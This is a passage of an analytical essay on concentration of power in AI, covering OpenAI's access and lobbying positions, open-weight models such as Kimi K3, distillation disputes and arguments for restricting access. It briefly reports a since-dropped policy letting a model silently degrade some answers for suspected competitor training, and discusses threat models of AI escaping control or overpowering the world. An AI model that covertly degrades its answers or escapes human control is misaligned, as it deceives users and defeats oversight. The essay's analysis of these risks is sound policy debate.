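Altman sometimes asks for more than access. In an August interview with David Senra, he said he wanted people to "deeply control the future", as TechRadar reported in *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. The fullest answer from inside OpenAI comes from Dean Ball of its Strategic Futures team. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that individuals need both access to their tools and control over almost all aspects of them, and that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy. Ball thus concedes much of the critics'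 case, but he was giving a personal view and didn't propose any particular limit on OpenAI.

More suppliers would help, but a new supplier needs more than a model. In a 2024 article in Nature, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examined the model, data, human labour, software frameworks and compute that go into a large AI system. They agreed that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, which helps with oversight and experiments. But publishing a model doesn't lower the price of chips or cover the wages of the people who label data and correct a model's answers.

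Widder, Whittaker and West also explained how a company can gain from giving software away. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free frameworks that developers use to build AI models. The companies can more easily hire engineers who have learned these frameworks, and outside researchers produce work that fits into the companies' systems. They concluded that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI.

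West is also co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which applied the analysis to the AI market. In *Artificial Power*, the institute recalled that newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection had seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023. Two years later, the main American players were big technology companies, Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which relied on the big technology companies for money. The established companies could also reach customers more easily. Cloud providers were adding AI features to software that businesses already used, and raising the price. The institute's list left out the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had upset American technology shares in January 2025, so the market was less closed than the institute implied.

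Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari, two researchers at the AI Now Institute, have since applied the argument to whole countries. In July 2026 the institute publicised their case that Europe can't achieve independence in AI while it depends on three American cloud providers. A country that trained its own model might still have to rent the machines to run it.

Some people inside the industry also worry about control over research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, complains that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research are permissible. He was arguing against people who want to centralise AI for safety, but his complaint applies just as well to a company that sells its models to everyone and keeps its methods private.

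Companies have an ordinary business reason to keep control of their models. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* explains that fewer firms would pay to develop an expensive model if rivals could copy it at once. It also warns that a company controlling both a model and the products around it can use that position to shape standards and make customers more dependent. This can happen even if nobody intended it at the start.

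### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI's best answer to these criticisms is that laws should constrain companies where customers can't. In his April blog post, Altman said it was important that the democratic process "remains more powerful than companies". Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, set that against a record that went beyond OpenAI's campaigns in California. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.)

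OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It was also backing an Illinois bill to limit its liability when people used its models to cause serious harm. The bill would have protected OpenAI as long as it hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. Newton saw this as a company writing rules to limit its own accountability, and asked AI companies to "let the rest of us have a vote".

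Nemitz makes a similar complaint about Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate influence, found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that the resulting code was softer on copyright and discrimination. Altman also once threatened to stop operating in the EU if OpenAI couldn't comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the threat within days.

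Some evidence counts against the critics. OpenAI was the first American company to sign the European code, and by June 2026 it was supporting three state safety laws and mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, is scathing about the company but offers a sympathetic reading of its campaign against SB 1047, that OpenAI may have objected to a state setting the rules, or to details of the bill, more than to its aims. That would fit its current request for a single federal standard. Still, the bill contained several measures that OpenAI's policy paper proposed less than two years later, such as audits and incident reporting. It would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which is close to what OpenAI now calls a "right to AI".

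Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that a key question for many readers of the policy paper was how far to trust OpenAI's words and motives. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and critics sometimes judge OpenAI by tests it would struggle to pass. Nemitz accuses it of fighting regulation and also suspects it of wanting regulation that only large companies can afford. Both could be true if OpenAI favours whichever rules cost it least, but then neither supporting nor opposing a law would count in its favour.

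A better test is whether a law can make OpenAI do something it doesn't want to do. California's SB 53 can, at least on transparency, because companies can't opt out of it. Lobbying is a normal part of making such laws, and companies often know things about a bill's effects that legislators don't. But a company that hires lobbyists has far more influence over the rules than a ChatGPT subscriber does.

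### Dependence on a well-meaning company

Even if OpenAI kept prices low, treated everyone fairly and welcomed sensible laws, the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination would give a reason to be uneasy. Pettit says one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to take that person's interests or views into account, even if it never does so. On this account, even the slave of a benevolent master isn't free, because the master could stop being kind at any moment.

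People who depend on someone else's goodwill often, without being told to, flatter that person and avoid offending them. A newspaper that did all its research with one company's model might hesitate to investigate that company, even if nobody there had ever threatened it.

People also depend on supermarkets, but a supermarket doesn't dominate its customers, because they can shop elsewhere and the law limits its reasons for turning them away. The argument from dependence is therefore stronger when people need AI badly, have few suppliers to choose from, and have no legal protection. Losing ChatGPT today would be a nuisance for most users. Losing the "personal AGI" that OpenAI hopes to give everyone would be much worse for someone who relied on it for their job, medical advice and dealings with the government.

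Pettit describes two ways to protect people from domination. People can have enough power to resist others, or the law can remove others' ability to interfere arbitrarily. OpenAI's case for access relies mainly on giving people power. But ChatGPT gives users power mostly in their dealings with one another and with landlords, employers and officials. It gives them little power in a dispute with OpenAI, which can close their accounts.

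Ball explains why this problem may be worse with AI than with earlier technologies. Barak worried about governments that no longer need officials who might refuse an order. Ball adds soldiers and taxpayers, since ordinary people have always had leverage from being able to withhold their cooperation. If machines can do the fighting, the administration and most of the productive work, people lose that leverage. Ball thinks this could happen even while elections continue, and borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that people have no power to enforce. This is a warning for critics who rely only on regulation, since governments also need a reason to listen. But access doesn't replace the leverage people had when others needed their labour, because it gives them influence over OpenAI only while OpenAI needs their money, data or goodwill.

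### The comparison with electricity

Altman often compares AI to electricity. At a conference in March 2026 he said he saw a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* imagined someone unable to pay an intelligence bill. Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter* reported that the remark set off a debate about who might eventually control AI. The fuller quotation in Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) puts Altman in a better light, because he adds that people will use it "for whatever they want to use it for", just as electricity customers choose what to plug in. But the words "from us" still describe a single seller.

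In some ways the comparison favours OpenAI. A grid delivers the same current to a cottage as to a factory, and electric motors let small workshops use machines that once needed a steam engine. But control of the industry didn't spread with access to electricity. About two-thirds of American homes had electricity by 1930. As access grew, holding companies (companies that own controlling shares in others) bought up local utilities, and by the early 1930s a handful of them controlled most of the privately owned part of the industry.

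Customers' growing use of electricity did not stop this. New York and Wisconsin had set up commissions to regulate utilities in 1907, and other states followed, but a state commission struggled to supervise a group that operated in many states. Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. In 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up most of the big groups. The companies had fought the bill by flooding Congress with telegrams, and a Senate investigation found that many of the people named as senders had not sent them.

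OpenAI's policy paper cites the New Deal as a precedent for its proposals. Nemitz answers that industrialists fiercely resisted those reforms, which created binding obligations. Regulation usually required electric utilities to serve everyone in their area who paid, charge rates that a commission accepted as reasonable, and follow a set procedure before cutting anyone off. By contrast, the "right to AI" in OpenAI's paper, as Salvaggio describes it, is a request that governments treat access to AI as they have treated access to electricity, perhaps with subsidies, and speed up the building of energy infrastructure. Neither measure would give customers a claim against OpenAI.

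This history also complicates the critics' case. Insull called for state regulation in 1898, partly because it would protect private utilities from competitors and from cities that wanted to run the business themselves. Customers might likewise have less power over a regulated AI monopoly than over an unregulated company with several rivals.

AI companies are weaker than utilities in one respect, because a customer can open an account with another AI company in minutes, while a household can't easily switch to another set of wires. They are stronger in other respects. Electricity doesn't convey its supplier's opinions, but an AI company influences how its model answers questions about an election. It can also see much of what its customers type, and may keep a better model for itself.

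Another of Altman and Pachocki's comparisons suits the critics better. In a footnote to their June plan, they say cars became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. Governments imposed most of these on manufacturers and drivers, and more driving alone didn't give Americans safer cars.

### Switching, rivals and public pressure

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the critics overstate its customers' dependence, since those customers can leave. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its models, and OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War. Desmarais reported that some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) describes a campaign called QuitGPT that formed around OpenAI's ties to American politics. A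 monopoly's customers couldn't have switched to a competitor in protest. The possibility of losing customers can also restrain a company before it acts.

That restraint is much weaker where rivals share an interest than where they differ, as they did over the Pentagon. A customer who left OpenAI over its lobbying on the European code could turn to Google, Microsoft or Meta, but all three had lobbied on it too.

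A company with a billion users is also more exposed to public pressure than a small laboratory that sells nothing. Reporters investigate it, legislators use its product at home, and its mistakes affect voters everywhere. heise suggested that OpenAI's commitment against concentrated power might be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. If so, the pressure had some effect, though OpenAI conceded much less by publishing a principle than it would by giving up control.

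But a large user base can also protect a company. In 2015, when New York's mayor proposed to limit the number of cars working for Uber, the company added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the limit and urged them to complain. The city shelved the plan. People who rely on ChatGPT every day might sincerely oppose limits on OpenAI in the same way.

Governments can also become dependent on AI companies. Gizmodo reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, once said she expected a federal "backstop" for the financing of its data centres, and that Altman expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort". Both later backed away from the idea. Still, the more of a country's work runs on one company's models, the harder it is for the government to let that company fail or to punish it severely.

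Public pressure also depends on what the public knows. People could boycott OpenAI over its military contract because they had heard about it, but they couldn't have done so over a model the company was using only internally.

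## The case for giving away the weights: only a copy of one's own limits the maker

People who want AI companies to publish their models' weights mostly share OpenAI's stated aim of keeping AI out of the control of a few firms. But they don't believe that giving people accounts can achieve it, because a customer needs the maker's permission to use a model and someone with a copy of the weights doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic objects that a developer can't revoke access to weights it has released, while supporters consider this the main advantage of open weights.

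### How a free model limits a paid one

An open-weight model can protect even people who never download it, because it gives them somewhere else to go. Suppose an insurer pays a closed provider to summarise claims. An open model could do the work for 2 cents a claim, including hosting and staff. The closed model's summaries are slightly better, which is worth 1 cent a claim to the insurer, and moving to new software would cost another cent a claim over the first year. The insurer will stay as long as

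*price of the closed model ≤ cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's extra quality + cost of switching*

so the provider can charge up to 4 cents. Without the open model, the limit would be whatever rival closed providers charged. If there were no rivals, it would be whatever a summary was worth to the insurer, which might be 50 cents.

The same calculation applies when a provider demands something other than money, such as the right to keep the insurer's documents. Konwinski gives a real example, a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. It couldn't have applied the policy to a copy running on somebody else's machine.

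Customers can also switch to a rival's closed model, but the rival can raise its prices or retire the model. Nobody can raise the price of weights that thousands of people already have, and a host that overcharged for running them would lose customers to another host.

Running an open model still costs money. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that an AI provider's costs rise with use in a way that most software companies' costs don't. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on July 23, 2026 that open models aren't "magically cheap", because everything runs on the same hardware. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be the cheapest option for any task and is counting on its own chips and data centres to get there. If it succeeds, few customers will have a reason to leave. They would still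 benefit from having the option to switch to an open model, because OpenAI couldn't later raise its prices far above the cost of running one.

The limit is tightest on routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so its rankings probably overstate the shift to open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2026 that open models produced about a quarter of all AI output.

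One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave the other 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. But that 5% would include the problems on which a better model is worth most, so an open model restrains an AI company least where that company is furthest ahead. The restraint also weakens over time if the open model's maker keeps its next model private, because the released copies fall further behind the closed models.

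### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, tested these ideas on a large scale. It launched a model called Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. By July 28 anyone could download them. With 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), K3 was the largest open-weight model so far. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, called it clearly the strongest too. He noted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

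Moonshot had a practical reason to give K3 away. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, explained in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on machines they have already paid for. That extra capacity is more valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access.

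Developers quickly saw that Chinese models could help them bargain. Replit sells a coding service built on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could put pressure on prices and that K3 had done very well at design in early tests. Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models behind an API, announced that it would publish the weights of its next one.

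K3 saved users less money than many people assumed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that its API prices were only modestly below those of the leading American models. It also tended to use more tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) to finish a task, and on one word-puzzle test it cost more to run than Fable. Mowshowitz thought K3 would usually lose to the top closed models and was too expensive to replace the small, cheap open models that handle routine work.

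A downloaded copy also doesn't show how its maker trained the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine. Moonshot can't set the price of a downloaded copy of K3 or withdraw it, but users still start with whatever Moonshot trained into the model.

The Trump administration was already considering restrictions on Chinese models before K3 launched, and afterward it weighed a ban on the most advanced ones. Lambert quotes reports of earlier plans, including an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House on July 23 not to crack down on open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

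A government would find it hard to ban a file that people can copy. Stout (2026) reviewed the legal options in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American firms need a licence to export to, wouldn't stop an American from downloading K3. The main law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has more power over companies that sell services, such as the hosts that most users of large open models depend on. It could make K3 hard to use, even though people would keep their copies.

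K3 also complicates Altman's choice between democracies that share AI and authoritarian states that use it to cement their power. The day after the launch, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. An authoritarian government may have its own reasons for wanting the world to use Chinese models. Still, a Chinese company had released an open-weight model stronger than any from an American company.

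### The letter of July 24

Huang posted the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, a week after K3's launch. It doesn't mention China. Nvidia and its co-signatories compare open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet, and make three main arguments about power.

Advocates of open weights argue first that they increase competition among model developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies. A start-up can adapt a published model without paying to train one from scratch. Second, they argue that customers can avoid lock-in. A hospital that spends two years adapting a downloaded model to its own records can keep the result for as long as it likes.

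The third argument is about safety. Outsiders may be unable to detect a breach or fault in a closed model, and if a country relies on a few such models, each becomes a "single point of failure". This is a good argument for using several models but a weaker one for open weights, because organisations that all adopted the same open model would share its flaws.

The letter admits that modified versions of an open model are difficult to trace or reverse. It says defenders should have models as capable as those attackers use, since a ban would hurt defenders too. It also asks the government for shared datasets, evaluation tools, and more compute for start-ups and researchers. These requests imply that weights alone don't make a newcomer competitive.

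Many of the signatories stood to profit. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and companies like Replit would pay less for the AI inside their products. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz accused them of wanting a cheap supply of something they buy while keeping their own products closed, and quoted people who were waiting for Microsoft to publish the code of Windows. Their interests don't make the argument wrong, and cheaper models would also help many people outside these companies. But the signatories had little reason to ask whether power would simply move from companies that make models to companies that sell chips and cloud services.

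Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't among the 25 original signatories. On July 22 Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which the company hadn't spelled out. The spokesperson also said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

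When asked about the proposed ban the next day, Brockman said that AI was "very important to democratize" and that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not oppose a ban outright (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On the day the letter appeared, Altman said he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary models and was "glad to see this" (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*).

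OpenAI then signed over the weekend of July 25 and 26. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported the addition, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google had also joined. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic declined to sign, though it said it had never advocated a ban.

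By signing the letter, OpenAI endorsed a warning that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", and OpenAI is one of those providers. Mowshowitz thought the signature meant nothing because OpenAI gave up nothing, and the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. The signature may still have a small effect. OpenAI would now find it more embarrassing to lobby for broad restrictions on open weights, though it could still ask for a "national framework" that amounted to much the same thing.

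### The dispute over distillation

Part of the quarrel over K3 was about how Moonshot built it. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable on an industrial scale. He said Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and wrote that supporting open source didn't mean letting Chinese firms take American intellectual property. TechRadar reported that Moonshot denied the accusation.

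Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Creating fake accounts breaks Anthropic's rules, but lawyers disagree about whether training on the answers is theft. The letter calls distillation a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on earlier work. It accepts that unlawful extraction is a problem, but asks for narrow legal remedies instead of sweeping limits on distillation. OpenAI signed this defence of distillation while its own terms forbade customers to use the technique against OpenAI, and after it had pressed the government to act against Chinese distillation. These positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to unauthorised distillation, though OpenAI decides in its own terms what is authorised.

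The dispute matters for the balance of power because open models would be a poor check on closed companies if they depended on those companies' outputs. The closed companies could then hold back their rivals by guarding their APIs better. OpenAI already uses software and human reviewers to look for warning signs, such as customers trying to extract a model's reasoning or generating huge amounts of training data. Stout thinks the remedy belongs with API owners because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. Restricting open models instead would protect companies from the consequences of their own weak security.

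Several people who studied K3 doubted that distillation explained most of its quality. Lambert thought it had contributed a relatively small amount at most. Mowshowitz considered it clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company that complains about distillation, wrote that it couldn't explain away K3's performance. If they're right, better-guarded APIs would slow Moonshot down without stopping it.

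### Dean Ball's objection

Ball raised a different worry about K3 in a July 17 post on X, which a critic of the post, onusoz (2026), shared in full. Ball argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, because they discourage companies from investing in chips and data centres.

The reasoning depends on how AI companies recover their costs. In an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted in June, Ball wrote that a lab has only the few months after a release to do this before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A free model of nearly the same quality shortens that period. If investors expect lower profits, they will put less money into the next model.

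Ball expects that if open weights dominated, the state would probably have to pay for frontier training. Governments would then provide AI as a public good, an outcome he calls "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". He says every advocate of open weights he has met ultimately concedes that this would be the result. While he worked in the White House, self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing at least $10 billion and perhaps over $100 billion, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

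The objection is serious for anyone worried about concentrated power, although the word "communism" drew most of the attention. A government that paid for a country's AI could decide what the AI learned to do. People might then depend on a single state instead of a few companies, and the state also controls the police and the army.

Lambert describes Ball as "personally supportive of open models", while pointing out that he now works at OpenAI. In the same post Ball called talk of banning open source one of the "dumber motifs" of AI policy, and said he might accept open weights for models as risky as K3. But he predicted that the administration's best strategy would be to create enough regulatory risk to scare banks and other regulated firms away from Chinese models. He wrote that a warning about possible backdoors needn't be "that well justified". Stout called this protectionism without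 the usual burden of proof.

Stout's main reply is that a cheap, interchangeable product doesn't have to come from the state. Private companies and volunteers supply open-source software, including Linux, the free operating system that became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Companies shifted to making their profits from data, distribution and applications. Stout argues that free models pose little threat if customers keep paying extra for frontier ones, and that if customers stop, they have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price. Ball can't claim both that the frontier is very valuable and that open weights will end the investment needed to reach it.

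Free copying could discourage labs from developing new models. People value new medicines highly, yet drug companies would develop fewer of them if rivals could sell copies from the first day, which is why governments grant patents. Linux is an imperfect precedent because it grew through many contributions over decades, whereas a lab has to spend a fortune on a frontier model before anyone can use it.

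Stout argues more convincingly that private companies have reasons to pay for models they give away. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, hoping to sell more chips. If enough companies do the same, the state need not take over. The public would then rely on chipmakers and cloud providers to keep publishing good models for as long as it suited their business. That is better than relying on one AI company, but the public still wouldn't be independent.

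Stout also doubts that Chinese labs are giving models away now to charge monopoly prices later, since it's hard to see how they would recover the money. That is true of models they have already released, but they could drive out competitors and then keep the next model closed. Lambert suspects that Chinese officials expect profits to follow once Chinese AI is widely used, as happened with cars and solar panels.

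Lambert accepts Ball's economics but disputes his conclusion. He writes that strong open models lower closed labs' valuations and leave them less profit to reinvest, which slows progress towards the most powerful AI. He thinks this is good for society because it gives people more time to solve hard problems and lets more of them influence what happens. He doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

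Lambert thinks it is safer for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones match them, so that people can prepare. He would therefore leave the leading companies with a temporary advantage and rely on open models to keep it from lasting. Some supporters of open weights would reject this position.

### Konwinski's research commons

Konwinski looks for a way to reach the frontier without permission from the companies already there. He rejects "openness at all costs", partly because he takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He also thinks openness alone can't solve the problem. The full cost of training a new frontier model is billions of dollars. Universities that produced many of the underlying ideas can't afford this, so their researchers have to join a private lab or study systems that someone else chose to release. Konwinski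 calls this a "permissioned frontier".

He proposes a research commons, an institution shared by universities, industry and the public, with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Researchers could then build new systems and test safety methods without joining a leading lab, and entrepreneurs could turn the results into businesses. Because governments, philanthropists and companies would all fund it, the commons would be less exposed to Ball's objection than a data centre funded only by the state.

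Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it, although telecom and computing companies had a strong incentive to create a closed system. The example shows that people can keep a technology open on purpose. But sharing a protocol costs almost nothing, and chips are harder to share because two researchers can't use the same one at the same time.

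He concedes that the commons wouldn't match the budgets of the biggest labs, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook. K3 gives that hope some support. Moonshot had far less money and compute than its American rivals, and said that improvements in design and training made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. Lambert traces one of those improvements to ideas that academics did much to develop, which reached frontier-scale models in under two years.

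Konwinski doesn't say who would decide which projects got the compute. Whoever decided would be granting the kind of permission he objects to companies granting, although a public institution could at least be required to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

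## The case for restricting access: wide distribution also arms attackers

Konwinski wants many more people to work at the frontier of AI, but he also takes seriously the harm some of them could do with it. People who give that risk priority think access to the most dangerous abilities should be limited to a small group for as long as possible. Most of them don't want AI companies to be powerful either. They would rely on laws, inspectors and courts, which can restrain a company without giving everyone its most dangerous product.

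### Early objections to OpenAI's founding idea

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week of OpenAI's launch that December, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's founders to imaginary idealists in 1920 who fear that one country will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. The idealists discover how to build a bomb from the parts of a Model T car and mail the instructions to every household, even though a badly assembled bomb would destroy half the planet. This prevents any country from having a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

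Altman had said that many AIs would stop the occasional Dr. Evil, but Alexander worried more about a Dr. Amoral, who isn't malicious but doesn't believe that AI could escape human control. A careful Dr. Good would spend years testing a powerful system before switching it on. If Dr. Good publishes the research during that time, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so "the most careless person in the world" determines how soon such a system is switched on. Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks, when someone emailed Musk a link. Sutskever's January 2016 email about becoming less open was a response.

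Alexander's argument is strongest if AI improves very suddenly. He gave the example of a system that is as intelligent as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by February 1. Progress has been fast, but much slower than in his example. In September 2026, Altman said that ChatGPT's first model could barely carry on a conversation and that models now prove Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). That improvement took almost four years and many releases, which gave people time to learn how the models behave.

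Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need computing on a very large scale, and was more afraid of secret projects that had it. He was right about how much computing training takes. But running a finished model takes far less, so the worry about Dr. Amoral still partly applies when a company publishes its model's weights.

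Alexander didn't think an AI monopoly was much to fear. If one company came to dominate AI as Microsoft had dominated software, rivals might overtake it or the government could break it up. The company could escape the government only if its AI became strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone could respond. But if AI could advance that quickly, a malicious person with OpenAI's published research might do the same, so publishing that research would be reckless.

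The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. A government that depends on a company may hesitate to break it up long before the company could defeat an army. Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but thought the difference trivial compared with human extinction. Readers who think extinction much less likely than he did, or tyranny much more likely, will choose differently. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that even AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

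Nick Bostrom analyzed the race between careful and careless developers in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). When everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their data and compute, so more of them are close to the front. Suppose the leader finishes a powerful system and then needs six months to build controls for it. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, taking the time means letting a less careful developer pass it. A safety measure that makes the system slower creates the same problem, because a rival can leave it out.

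Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, granted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI. But he expected compute to matter more once everyone had the algorithms, which would favour people and governments already rich and powerful, though he added that some might prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory got lucky. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from the same published design could share a flaw. Even if they did balance one another, humans might not benefit, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species they once lived alongside. He did favour openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

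In early 2023 Altman showed a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Altman had written that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance should be widely shared, and he later published that sentence unchanged. Soares agreed about the benefits, but he expected early AGIs to be able to overpower the rest of the world, so equal access at that stage sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought everyone should have similar access once the dangerous period was over. He also doubted that releasing weak systems would prepare anyone for a later system that had to work the first time.

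Soares was nearly as sceptical about sharing governance in the short term, because he expected a committee to be bad at preventing a catastrophe. He also opposed rule by a small cabal. Still, if the public has neither access nor a say, it can only hope that the people in charge are careful and decent. Alexander's appeal to government avoids this problem, at least where the government answers to voters.

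These objections concerned sharing research, which OpenAI has largely stopped doing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early critique, argued that OpenAI's publications would help create rivals who cared less about safety. But selling access also gives abilities to people who might misuse them, and for that risk OpenAI still relies on Altman's original answer to the question about Dr. Evil.

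### When many defenders can outweigh a few attackers

That answer assumes that people who mean well, because they are far more numerous, will stop the few who don't. Whether they can depends on how many attacks they have to stop. Suppose a billion people have a capable model and one in ten million wants to cause serious harm with it. That makes 100 attackers. Suppose each makes one attempt, and everyone else, helped by the same model, has a 99% chance of stopping it. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

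*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

A defense that stops about 99 of every 100 attacks works very well against scams, but it will probably fail against attackers who are each trying to start a pandemic, because one success could be enough.

Restricting the model might reduce the number of attackers to ten, and the chance of a success to about 10%. But it might also leave defenders with weaker tools. If they then stopped only 90% of attempts, ten attackers would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once, and the restriction would have gained nothing. (All these numbers are invented, and they leave out what defenders learn from a failed attack.)

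The relative costs of attack and defense matter, as well as the number of people on each side. Bostrom imagined that engineering a destructive microorganism might become cheap while protecting everyone from it remained extremely expensive. He expected that, in a world with many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident. Giving well-meaning people AI would help only if it also made protection cheaper.

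The maker of a closed model can make misuse less likely by refusing some requests, watching for suspicious behaviour and closing accounts. None of these measures works once a user has downloaded the weights. The risk of arming attackers is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing a dangerous model's weights than against selling access to it, and it doesn't apply to most everyday uses of ChatGPT.

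### Anthropic's position on open weights

When Anthropic declined to sign the July letter on open weights, critics accused it of protecting its closed-model business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected the accusation. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, he calls open-weight models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to work for legitimate American businesses.

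His main fear, which has little to do with open weights, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. He would deny China advanced chips and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells models to the American government and military, so its concern is which state has the capability, and that this "is not a safety argument". The criticism is fair but incomplete, because who holds power is a proper subject for political argument, and people can reasonably fear one government more than another.

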